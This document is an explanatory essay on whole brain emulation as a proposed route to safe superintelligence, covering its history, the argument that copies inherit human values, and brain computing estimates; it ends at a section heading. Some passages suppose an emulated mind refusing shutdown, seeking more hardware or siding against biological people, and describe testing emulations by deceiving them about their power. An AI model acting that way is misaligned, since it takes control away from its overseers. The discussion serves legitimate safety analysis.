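# Whole brain emulation as a route to safe superintelligence: the argument, the computing estimates and the mapping of the brain

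## What whole brain emulation is and why it was proposed

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. A laboratory would record the brain's structure in very fine detail, build a computer model from the record and run the model, which should behave much as the original brain would have. Older writing calls this "uploading" and the resulting software an "upload". Nobody has done it for a human, or faithfully for any other animal, though neuroscientists have built models that reproduce some of what a worm's or a fly's nervous system does.

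Whole brain emulation interests people who work on AI safety because they worry about superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) uses that term for an intellect far ahead of the best human minds in nearly everything, including social skill and general wisdom. Engineers who design such a mind from scratch must also give it acceptable goals, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. The argument for emulation is that an emulated person would start out with a human being's goals and scruples. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this hope. In the first, emulation replaces other kinds of AI as the route to very powerful machines. In the second, it increases the number of trusted human thinkers during the dangerous years when somebody else is building those machines.

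### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A brain processes information mainly through neurons, cells that specialise in signalling. A typical neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own down a longer fibre called the axon. The signal it sends is a spike, a pulse of voltage lasting about a millisecond, which the cell fires when its inputs push it past a threshold. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength. Activity strengthens some and weakens others, and over days or weeks it also adds and removes synapses. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity and take them to be the basis of learning and memory.

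A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, or roughly 2,000 synapses per neuron. The synapse count is much less certain than the neuron count. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* puts it between 180 and 320 trillion. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, a fruit fly 140,000 and a mouse 70 million.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, synapse by synapse. It matters for whole brain emulation because people probably differ most in their wiring. Neurons follow much the same rules in everyone, but each person's experiences shape their synapses differently. Brains also contain hormones, glia (non-neuronal cells that support neurons and have many other functions), and signalling chemicals that spread beyond single synapses. It is not yet known how much of this a faithful copy would need.

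### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level workings of some other machine. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, borrowed it to mark a contrast with simulation, and they gave the contrast a mathematical form. Take a system with internal state x(t) at time t. It receives input I and changes according to a rule f, so that

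x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),

and it produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The steps inside have to correspond as well as the results.

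No model of a brain could strictly meet this standard. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference grows until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The copy would then do something the original might have done.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference between emulation and imitation with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer would find the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains very little of the information in its writer's brain,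 so very many different brains could have written it. Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar argument against reconstructing people from recordings of their whole lives. They estimate that a lifetime's recording would contain under 2 × 10^14 bits, while a reconstruction would have to recover at least 10^14 synaptic strengths and their locations among some 10^22 possible connections.

Much of the safety case depends on an emulation copying whatever produces a person's behavior, not just the behavior itself. If the person is kind, there is then at least a reason to expect the copy to be kind in new situations. A program that merely matches how a kind person has behaved so far gives little assurance about situations nobody recorded, and a superintelligence would mostly face situations of that kind.

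An emulation would have the same internal workings as the brain only down to some level of detail, since nobody proposes to track every atom. The approach depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour does not depend on the small-scale particulars. A physicist can predict the light from a laser without following each atom in it, for example, but cannot predict turbulent flow without including the small eddies, because they feed into the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulence at every scale. They polled the experts at a workshop they held in Oxford in 2007, and most thought the right level lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track electrical currents and chemical concentrations inside each cell. Two were more optimistic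 about coarser models, and two suspected that early emulations would need the states of protein complexes. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as unresolved.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of behaviour typical of the species from one that recognisably reproduces a single individual, with most of that individual's memories and skills. The second kind is better for safety, because the aim is to copy someone whose character others have reason to trust.

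### From a preserved brain to a running copy

Whole brain emulation involves scanning a preserved brain, turning the scan into a working model, and running the model with a body or a virtual environment.

To scan a brain, technicians fix the dead tissue chemically and image it finely enough to show individual synapses, usually after cutting it into slices some tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. Scanning at this level of detail destroys the brain, and non-destructive methods run into physical limits. In cats, each heartbeat moves the brain by 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres. The natural drift of water molecules keeps magnetic resonance imaging from resolving anything much below 8 micrometres, while the thinnest axons are about 0.05 micrometres across. So the person to be copied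 has either died already or accepts death as part of the procedure. A team that later finds it failed to record some important molecule cannot rescan the same brain, which is why *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* recommends scanning at least one complete mouse brain beforehand, and plausibly many.

The scan shows the brain's structure, but a model also needs values for how each neuron responds to its inputs, how strong each synapse is, whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, and how all of this changes with experience. Many of these values cannot be determined from structure alone. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore count recording activity in living brains as a core capability, alongside mapping and modelling. They expect that recording every neuron in a living human brain will remain impossible for the foreseeable future. Their plan is to learn the relation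 between structure and function in small animals, where scientists can hope to measure both, and then apply that relation to larger brains.

Finally, the model needs something to perceive and something to move. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, thought that an upload without any connection to the world would probably go mad or try to kill itself. He supposed that even crude eyes and fingers might be enough to make its life worth living and to let it work as a mathematician or novelist. A fuller connection would pass simulated light and sound to the model, supply the hormones a body would, and translate the model's output into movement and speech.

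None of these steps requires anyone to understand how a brain thinks. Hanson compared the task to porting a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if they know the language it is written in. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as synapses and cells. This comparison is probably the main reason anyone expected emulation to arrive before AI designed from scratch. Sandberg and Bostrom accept the comparison but add that researchers would still need some idea of how the brain works to know which data to collect and how to tell whether a model is right.

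### How the idea developed

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea back to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts one by one. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a surgical procedure for it in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). The patient lies awake while a surgeon, probably a machine, examines a clump of about 100 neurons and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program. If switching makes no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves to the next clump, until the whole mind is running on a computer.

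Moravec proposed mind transfer as a way for people to keep up with machines, not as a way to make AI safe. He expected machines to outclass human beings however benevolent their makers made them. When he retold the story in *After Life* (1989), he dwelt on what would happen after the transfer. The person thinks a thousand times faster, makes copies, and soon begins to edit the program, starting with the tendency to get bored. "Your new abilities will dictate changes in your personality," he wrote. Moravec found this attractive, but it should worry anyone who wants an emulation because of the values it starts with, since those values may change too.

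Hanson, an economist, supposed that AI would be very hard to build and asked what would happen if uploads came first. He focused mostly on copying. An upload could duplicate itself as fast as factories could supply the hardware, and each copy would arrive fully trained, so wages should fall towards the lowest that any willing copy would accept. Uploads that value life even when it is hard and short would multiply fastest. His essay therefore already included the idea that competition might change what uploads care about, in a scenario he viewed with some enthusiasm.

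Bostrom's paper, written in 1997, was about when superintelligence might arrive, and uploading played no part in the original text. He estimated that matching the brain would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. For the software, he expected engineers to learn the brain's general principles, such as its learning rules and initial layout, and then train an artificial network much as a child learns. Such a machine would be neuromorphic AI, which borrows from brains in general and doesn't reproduce any particular person's character. Bostrom added uploading in a postscript of October 2005, as "an extreme version of the bottom-up method". By then IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed his lower estimate. He observed that an upload on a fast computer would be weakly superintelligent, meaning that it would think as the original person did, only faster. Improvements to its architecture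 might later make it strongly superintelligent, meaning that it would think better as well as faster.

Whole brain emulation is a natural proposal if the hardware has existed since 2005, because the missing part is then the software, and every living person's brain contains a working example of it.

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom tried to work out the engineering of whole brain emulation. The roadmap grew out of the Oxford workshop, which deliberately left social and ethical questions aside. Its introduction gives several reasons for interest in emulation, including brain research, the economics of copyable workers and "digital immortality", but safer AI is not one of them. The safety argument is easier to find in *Whole brain emulation*, a short assessment by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that draws on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The organisation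 suggests that emulations might inherit human motives and might be easier to understand than other AI. But it also doubts that those motives would last in so strange an environment, and points out that human beings can already be selfish and cruel.

In a 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress in the 17 years since the roadmap. They found large advances in recording, mapping and modelling, in a field where fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. They list several motives for emulation and give one sentence to aligning machines with human values. Max Schons, the report's project lead, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that he took up the subject mainly to limit the dangers of advanced AI, but that the speed of AI development has since made him less certain that emulation would help.

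### The claims that the proposal needs

As a route to safe superintelligence, the proposal is a chain of five claims.

1. Hardware suffices. Existing or foreseeable computers can run a model of an entire human brain, detailed enough to count as an emulation, at a useful speed.
2. The missing software is the brain's own structure, and laboratories can map it. This includes whatever chemical detail turns out to matter, and it includes turning the map into a model that runs and learns.
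3. The copy has human values. It cares about what the original person cared about, and it goes on doing so in ordinary use.
4. Those values survive the growth to superintelligence, through faster running, mass copying and deliberate changes to the emulated brain.
5. All this can happen in time to matter, which in practice means before other kinds of AI have settled the question.

The claims depend on one another. If a faithful copy needs the chemistry inside every synapse, emulation takes more computing power, the scan has to capture far more, and emulation arrives later. Leaving out detail puts the copy's values at risk. Hanson expected that the first, not quite adequate brain models would get things like the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, and that most of them would go mad. A copy with a milder fault might be worse for safety, because it could pass for the original while its character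 drifted.

In the weaker version of the hope, emulated people only help with the arrival of other AI. None of them has to become superintelligent, though the copies would still run fast and in large numbers. But this version depends more on timing, because the emulations have to come before the other AI does. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, put human emulation "likely a few decades away". *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts AI of general human ability probably five to ten years away.

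## The argument that an emulated person would keep human values

There is a fairly simple argument that a faithful copy of a person's brain would have human values if it ran at ordinary human speed and nobody had tried to improve it. The argument is good for such a copy, but it gives less reassurance about safety than it first seems to.

### The argument in steps

1. A person's values depend on the brain. What someone wants, regrets or refuses to do follows from the state of their brain and the rules by which that state changes.
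2. A faithful emulation has the same states and follows the same rules, down to whatever level of detail the values depend on.
3. So the emulation starts out with the same values.
4. Nobody has to know which parts of the brain produce kindness or honesty, or be able to define those words. Whoever copies the whole brain copies them too, without specifying them or training them in.

*Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes Anders Sandberg, who expects software with the brain's internal causal structure to have the mind's higher functions too. Those functions would include values.

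Sandberg and Bostrom's equation for a brain, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), has no separate term for the person's values, which show up in how the person responds to successive inputs. A copy that matches the brain's states x and the rule f therefore has the same values, apart from the variation that noise in the brain already causes. For example, a copy of someone who would almost never betray a friend would also almost never do so.

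But the rule f also governs how people change. Grief, flattery and power change people, and they would change a faithful copy in the same way. The argument therefore shows that the copy would develop as the original would have in the same circumstances, which is weaker than showing that its values would stay the same.

Values may not depend only on the brain. Some philosophers think software could never feel anything, and they might say that a copy without feelings does not really value anything either. This matters a great deal for how people ought to treat emulations but much less for safety, because a copy that made the same choices as a kind person would be just as safe, whatever it felt. A more practical doubt is that people behave decently partly because of their circumstances, such as having friends they would hate to disappoint and jobs they could lose. A copy would respond to these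 in the same way, but somebody would have to provide them.

The argument was attractive mainly because designing a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a person, looked so hard. Salamon and Shulman, both then on the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2014), compared the two routes in a 2011 talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. Anna Salamon, who gave the talk, pointed out that values differ starkly even between animal species, and that the range of possible values is probably far larger. She argued that most ways of changing the world on a grand scale would kill everyone, so a designer who wants a powerful AI to leave room for people has little room for error. An emulation would start with human values. "They have our values," she said of emulations, and then, with a slide of marching soldiers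 on screen, she hedged, "They do care about your arrangement of atoms, maybe."

In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon mentions an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority believed that emulation would provide a safer route to AGI. A poll of enthusiasts is weak evidence. The first reason Salamon offers is more interesting, and it doesn't require emulations to be good. Psychologists already know a lot about people, so planners could choose candidates and design institutions for emulations before any existed. The claim that an emulation would be a familiar kind of mind is easier to defend than the claim that it would be a benevolent one.

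Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separates two of the supposed benefits of emulation and raises objections to each. Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the book, *Superintelligence 27*, list them as the claims that emulation's performance "is better understood" and that it "would inherit human values".

### Three uses for a copied person

People who make the inheritance argument have different plans for the copy, and the plans demand different things of it.

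The most ambitious plan is to enhance an emulated person step by step until they are superintelligent. The person's values would have to survive changes that no human has gone through, and the inheritance argument alone does not show that they would. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, rejected this plan at a 2019 workshop of the Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports that Goertzel considered emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and expected engineered systems to do better. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has helped to start several organisations concerned with AI risk, doubted that emulation would let people keep up with AI at all, just as, he said, little could have kept horses competitive with cars.

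A second plan is to leave the emulated people as they are and have copies of them work on the safety of other AI. Salamon and Shulman mostly had this in mind. They did not expect a world of emulations to last, since emulated researchers could also design AGI, and faster than living ones. But they thought passing through such a world would probably improve the odds of a good outcome. A project that was four years ahead of its rivals and could run its researchers a thousand times faster would have four thousand years of thinking time for safety work. The copies would have to keep their values through a long working life as software, but not through a redesign.

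Finally, researchers could study an emulation to learn what people value, and then build those values into a different kind of AI.

### A working specimen of human values

An emulation used only for study can be slow and expensive, and researchers would not need many. A copy that took a month to think a day's worth of thoughts would be useless as a colleague, but researchers, or an AI working for them, could still study it.

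Researchers could also study an emulated person in ways they can't study a living one. They could save the emulation's state, present a moral dilemma, then restore the saved state and present the same dilemma with the details in a different order, so that memory of the first answer couldn't affect the second. They could record every model neuron while the emulation decided. They could also let it think about a hard question for a very long time. Some people who work on AI safety believe that the conclusions humanity would reach after long reflection are a better guide to its values than its present opinions, and an emulation looks like a way to find out what those conclusions would be.

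The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition objects that much of the information is already available. Language models trained on an enormous amount of human writing contain a rich model of human values and moral reasoning. Psychologists can interview and survey living people and run controlled experiments on them, none of which requires anyone to die. If neuroscience can show how brains form values, for example through research on the circuits that handle reward, researchers will probably learn this long before anyone completes an emulation.

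This seems largely right. A language model may know a great deal about what people care about without caring about any of it. Emulation was attractive because, according to the inheritance argument, an emulated mind would care from the start. Researchers who use an emulation only as a specimen give up that advantage. They have to get the values out of the copy and into a different machine, so they still have to solve the problem of building values into an AI, which they had hoped to avoid.

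The other sources have gaps, because people leave things out of what they write and sometimes lie. A model trained on their writing may invent what is missing, as with the diary and the childhood memory. Living people can fill in much of this if asked, but only an emulation could forget a question and answer it afresh, or reflect for five hundred years.

Unfortunately, long reflection is also where an emulation is least likely to be accurate. The memo calls it the hardest case to emulate, speed up and validate. A copy that thinks for years must learn and forget as a real brain does, and any error in how the model changes its synapses could grow over those years. Nobody could check the result against the original person, who never did the thinking. Rerunning a single dilemma is much less demanding, since the copy needs to be accurate only for minutes or hours, and researchers might learn something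 from a specimen used this way.

One specimen would also show only one person's values. If people differ a lot, researchers would need more specimens, and each scan destroys another brain. The memo allows that emulations might help a little, or be worth having in the longer run. That estimate looks fair, but it falls well short of justifying building an emulation for this purpose.

### People can be cruel, and power can corrupt them

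Enhancing or employing an emulated person depends on the copy's own motives, so human character matters much more in these two cases. According to *Superintelligence 27*, one of Bostrom's objections was that humans are often not very nice and human nature may not be a desirable template. At the Carboncopies workshop, the foundation's chairman, Randal Koene, described the extreme case, in which a single bad actor uploads and ends up ruling everyone else like a god.

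Supporters usually answer that an AI that acquired its goals by accident might have no use for people at all, whereas even quite selfish humans generally want a world with other people in it. This is a reasonable argument about extinction, but it is less reassuring about cruelty, because an indifferent AI has no particular wish to torment people and a vindictive human may. An emulation might therefore make human extinction less likely but deliberate cruelty more likely, and someone who fears cruelty more than extinction could reasonably prefer the indifferent AI.

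Some supporters would rather rely on copying many different people. If a project copied a thousand engineers, psychologists and philosophers, a few might be dangerous, but the rest could restrain them. This depends on the copies being roughly equal in power and on their faults being independent. A thousand copies of one person would give no such protection, because they would all share the same faults.

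Corruption is a harder problem because it happens to decent people. A faithful copy would respond to power as the original would have, but hardly any candidate has held enough power for others to know what that response would be. Here the familiarity of human minds matters more than the goodness of the person copied. People have long experience of what power does to other people, and have invented courts, elections and audits to deal with it. Nobody has comparable experience with other kinds of minds. Salamon hoped to design "incentive compatible" institutions for emulations, meaning rules under which each participant does best by behaving as the designers intended. Existing institutions would need extensive changes, however, because they developed among people who age, think at about the same speed and cannot duplicate themselves.

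### Somebody must choose whom to copy

The argument that an emulation would inherit a person's values applies equally to good and bad values. An emulation's values would therefore depend on who chooses the person to copy and what they look for. A dictatorship, for example, could copy its most loyal officer. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, writes that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane in their moral sentiments, and loyal "to the existing order or human population". These qualities don't always go together, since the officer may be stable and loyal to the existing order but have no humane sentiments.

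The volunteers would be unusual too. Anyone who volunteered while alive would be agreeing to die for an unproven procedure. Such people are likely to tolerate more risk than most, and caution is one of the qualities a safety project would most want. Using brains preserved after natural death would avoid some of this problem, though only certain kinds of people arrange to have their brains preserved.

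Supporters can reply that somebody has to choose an AI's values too, and that choosing between people is at least a familiar task. Candidates have decades of conduct behind them and colleagues who can vouch for them. Once the copy exists, testers can also examine it far more thoroughly than they could an employee. Salamon and Shulman describe restarting a copy from the same saved state and testing it repeatedly before giving it a carefully limited role. To find out whether it would steal, testers can offer it a hundred different chances, and it will come to each one with no memory of the others. Since an emulation may live in a virtual environment, they can even let it believe that it has gained great power and see what it does.

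Such testing is an advantage over ordinary hiring, and probably the best practical point in favour of emulated staff, but it is also disturbing. Salamon compared it to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know when a guard is watching. She called it dystopian and accepted that moral objections might prevent anyone from doing it. Bradley and Saad (2025) describe a general tension between aligning AI systems, including emulations, and treating them ethically. The tension is unusually sharp here because, if the inheritance argument is correct, the testers propose to deceive and restart a person they picked for being good, and to delete the runs they no longer need. If they decide against this on moral grounds, they lose much of the evidence that the copy can be trusted.

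### A nearly faithful copy may be disturbed

The argument so far assumes a perfect copy. Bostrom thought that a sufficiently accurate emulation could in principle keep all of a person's beliefs, desires and personality, but he expected cruder methods to arrive first and to produce a distorted, roughly human mind. *Superintelligence 27* raises the concern that inheriting human values might require higher fidelity than making an agent that can do economically useful work. If so, laboratories will be able to produce capable emulations before they can produce trustworthy ones.

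At the Carboncopies workshop, Tallinn similarly imagined an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that are not quite human. He wondered what would happen if giving up part of an emulation's humanity brought some other advantage. The 2026 memo suggests that uploading someone could easily produce a person who is effectively drunk or insane.

The opposing view is that emulation is close to all-or-nothing. A brain model with serious faults will not hold a conversation or prove a theorem, so one that can do these things must reproduce nearly all of the brain's machinery correctly, including the machinery behind the person's motives. Designers of other kinds of AI can trade some safety for speed at every stage, but an emulation project has fewer chances to do so.

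The all-or-nothing reply is plausible for gross errors, since a model that produces only seizures would not be dangerous. But smaller errors might change an emulation's temper and judgement while leaving it able to do its job, as drugs and hormones can in people. Bostrom's worry therefore seems better founded than the reply.

The way engineers are likely to build the model makes things worse. A scan will leave many quantities unmeasured, and engineers will be tempted to fill them in by machine learning, adjusting the unknown numbers until the whole model performs well. But many different settings could perform well, and training does not favor the ones the person actually had. Such a model might behave just like its original for half a minute and then diverge over several weeks, as its artificial learning rules change it in ways a human brain would not have changed. Its values would come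 partly from the person and partly from the training, and the inheritance argument covers only the first part. To the extent that the training shaped it, the emulation has become a simulation in the roadmap's sense.

A fault like this would be hard to detect because the original person would be dead and could not be compared with the copy. The project could give the person a long series of questions and games before the scan, repeat them with the copy, and ask friends and relatives whether they recognise the person in it. These checks would catch obvious damage, but they would be much less likely to catch a change that appears slowly or only in situations the person had never faced. Shulman took the possibility of bad early copies seriously enough to ask in his title whether untrustworthy emulations could help to make trustworthy ones.

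### An AI may be easier to inspect than a person

The 2026 memo also questions whether a copied person deserves more trust than an AI. It argues that researchers can see much more of the internal states of a language model than of a human being, and that by the time emulation is possible they will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing AI systems. If people want a bounded and predictable mind, the memo argues, it is far easier to engineer one than to get one by copying a brain.

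An emulation is also software, so its operators can read every variable, pause it, and run it again from any point. This gives them about as much access to its internals as they would have to an AI's. But engineers choose an AI's architecture and training, and can change either to make the system easier to study. An emulation comes with the architecture that evolution left, which Salamon compared to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that nobody can follow it. Bostrom also conceded in 2014 that designers can build an AI to be understood, while people may understand how emulations will perform.

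The comparison has also shifted since the argument first appeared. In 2011 people knew something about human minds and almost nothing about general AI, so it made sense to prefer the human mind. Researchers now have a great many capable AI systems to experiment on and no human emulations. People still know human character better, having observed it from the outside over thousands of years of dealing with one another. But that knowledge comes from people in human circumstances, and an emulation would wake up after its own death, without its old body, as the property or the guest of whoever owned the computers. The memo expresses doubt that even a perfect copy would stay trustworthy in such strange conditions.

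The objection removes the presumption that an emulation would be safer than an AI, but it does not prove that the AI would be safer. A thorough inspection could reveal that an AI's goals are bad, or could miss this. A project would have to compare the particular person with the particular AI, and it would probably have better evidence about the AI.

### Having human values and being safe

Even a perfect copy of a good person might not be safe. People are reasonably safe to one another in large part because no one person can overpower everyone else, and copying a person's values doesn't preserve that balance. A decent person who became an emulation might refuse to let anyone switch them off, want more hardware, or side with other emulations in a quarrel with biological people. Ordinary human motives could lead to all of these without any error in the copy. A well-meaning emulation could also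 be wrong about something important.

The new circumstances could also make an emulated person more cautious. Salamon and Shulman suggested that someone who might live for a very long time would perhaps take fewer risks and plan further ahead. They added that an emulation would already have lived through one radical technological change, and so might take the dangers of the next one more seriously. But this safety would come from the emulation's situation and what it stands to lose, and its values could be exactly what they were before the scan.

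Hanson goes further, arguing that people worry too much about the values of future minds. He says that a sensible person choosing a country to retire to asks whether its laws will protect their property and keep the peace, and does not much care how the inhabitants answer surveys about values. He would judge robots the same way. The analogy helps show why values alone are not enough, but it assumes that the law will continue to bind those who become strong enough to ignore it. If it did not, it would matter a great deal whether they cared about the people it had protected.

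Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also focus mainly on dangers other than the emulation's character. They conclude that the risk probably depends on the order in which the different technologies arrive, and they think emulation would be safer on slower processors because its effects would be more gradual. They particularly emphasise computer security, arguing that emulation appears comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over computing time, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. Publishing the technology would make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, and perhaps more dangerous if they cannot.

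Their point about security applies even to the most carefully chosen emulation. A thief who obtained a copy of a trusted researcher could run it in secret, lie to it about where it was and who it was working for, and restart it from the saved file whenever it became suspicious. The thief could then use the researcher's skills even though the researcher's values had not changed.

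## Where the figure of 10^14 operations per second comes from

The belief that computers have been fast enough for whole brain emulation since 2005 depends on one number, 10^14 (a hundred trillion) operations per second. The number comes from comparing the human eye with the robot vision programs of the 1990s. It is a reasonable rough estimate of the computing needed to do what a brain does, but copying a particular brain probably takes thousands of times as much.

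### From the retina to the whole brain

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood the retina unusually well, and engineers had already written programs that did a similar job.

About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's output to the brain. Each carries a signal about an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina gets through about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching a retina therefore takes

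10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina by volume. Multiplying 10^9 by 10^5 gives 10^14.

Moravec checked the result against computer chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, which is one-thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This check adds little support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that fraction, and one part in three thousand might also have sounded plausible if the retina calculation had come out at 10^16.

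The scaling step is also uncertain. By Moravec's own figures, the brain has 100 billion neurons, a thousand times as many as the retina's 100 million, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume gives 10^12 operations per second. Volume may be the better guide, since many neurons elsewhere in the brain are larger than retinal ones and have more connections, but this choice alone changes the estimate a hundredfold.

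The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed estimates of this kind in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He gives them less weight than estimates built up from neurons and synapses, because he is unsure how much computing it would take to replicate everything the retina does and because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Some deep neural network models of retinal neurons suggest higher numbers, but he considers these even weaker evidence.

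Bostrom argued that any error probably makes the estimate too high. Detecting edges is a simple, ancient task that evolution has had a long time to make efficient, so he expected the cortex, which does the higher thinking, to contain at least as much redundancy as the retina. He later added that models of early hearing also scale up to about 10^14. This is some support, but scientists understand the retina and the early stages of hearing well, which is why engineers could write efficient programs to replace them. Shortcuts may be much harder to find for parts of the brain whose job nobody can yet describe.

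### Bostrom's count of signals

Bostrom used Moravec's figure as his lower estimate and worked out an upper one himself:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17.

He rounded this to 10^17 and counted each bit as one operation. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

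Some of these inputs now look too high. Neurons in the cortex fire perhaps one to five times a second on average, not a hundred. With 170 trillion synapses, one to five signals per second and the same 5 bits, the product is between about 10^15 and 4 × 10^15.

Other choices lowered the estimate. Bostrom noted that tracking the timing of signals to the nearest millisecond would multiply the total by about ten, but he left out this factor because he thought his other values were generous. He also left out the brain's chemical regulation, arguing that the balance of neurotransmitters, though crucial for a working brain, contains very little information compared with the synapses. That seems a fair simplification when estimating when machines might become intelligent, but it would be riskier in a copy of a particular person.

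### What 10^14 operations would pay for

10^14 operations per second is 1,000 operations per second for each of 100 billion neurons. Moravec said that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire up to a thousand precisely timed spikes per second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that do the work of about a thousand neurons at a time. For example, a vision program finds edges without simulating cells in the retina, and he imagined similar programs for the rest of the brain.

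With 170 trillion synapses, the budget allows about 0.6 operations per synapse per second, so a program could not read the strength of every synapse even once a second. A laboratory that had mapped a complete human connectome would have to compress it before running it on such a machine.

Compression could preserve the person if each substitute always gave the same outputs as the original group of neurons and changed with experience in the same way, because the rest of the brain would then carry on as before. In the roadmap's terms, the result could count as an emulation at the level of groups. But a group of a thousand neurons has about two million synapses, which differ from one person to the next. Nobody has a reliable way to turn some 86 million such groups into equivalents that need less computation, keep those differences and go on learning as the originals did.

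An experiment that Carlsmith describes suggests that it might be hard to find a substitute for a group of neurons. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulation of the 6502, an old and simple microprocessor. They could observe and alter anything in the chip, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They found some structure in the data but did not get a useful account of how the chip processes information. If the same is true of groups of neurons, engineers might not be able to work out what a substitute has to do, even from complete recordings.

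Bostrom also thought the saving in computing power might come too late for the first emulation. He expected researchers to learn how to simulate individual neurons and connect them properly at about the time they learned to replace groups of neurons with something that needs less computation. Unless they can build these replacements without first building a whole brain, he wrote, the saving will come only after somebody has created human-equivalent AI.

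None of this weakened Bostrom's own argument, because he wanted a network that learns by the brain's general principles, not a copy of a particular person's brain. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. One piece of evidence was an experiment on newborn ferrets, in which researchers routed visual signals to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and it became sensitive to visual features. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that scientists would know enough to build such a network by about 2012.

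A network of that kind would be neuromorphic AI, and the inheritance argument would not apply to it. So the proposal cannot combine the low computing estimate with the safety argument unless someone finds a way to compress a particular person's brain.

### The price of each level of detail

The 2008 roadmap estimates the computing power needed to model the brain at different levels of detail. For each level, it multiplies the number of things to track by the operations each needs per update and the number of updates per second. The least demanding model it considers has 10^13 connections between groups of neurons. At one operation per connection and 100 updates per second, that model needs 10^15 operations per second.

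The results are in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. Moravec counted instructions, which are a somewhat different unit. The conversion between the two varies between computers, but the differences between levels are far larger than that variation.

| What the model tracks | Main quantities | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^8 groups, 10^13 connections | 10^15 |
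| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 10^18 |
| Electrical currents within each cell | 10^15 compartments | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 100 in each of 10^16 compartments | 10^25 |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 1,000 in each compartment | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10 states for each protein | 10^27 |
| Where the complexes are in the cell | 100 states or locations for each | 10^30 |
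| Individual molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^43 |

These figures are rough. The inputs for spiking neurons, for example, multiply to 10^19, ten times the published total. The roadmap also assumes about six times as many synapses as the 170 trillion used here. Such errors hardly matter because the table covers 28 powers of ten. Zanichelli and colleagues quote the range as 10^15 to 10^30, leaving out the last row, and conclude that the hardware requirement is still radically uncertain.

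Moravec's method belongs in the first row, since he also replaced groups of neurons with something simpler. The levels that most experts at the Oxford workshop favoured require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, which is ten thousand to a hundred billion times Moravec's figure.

### Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15

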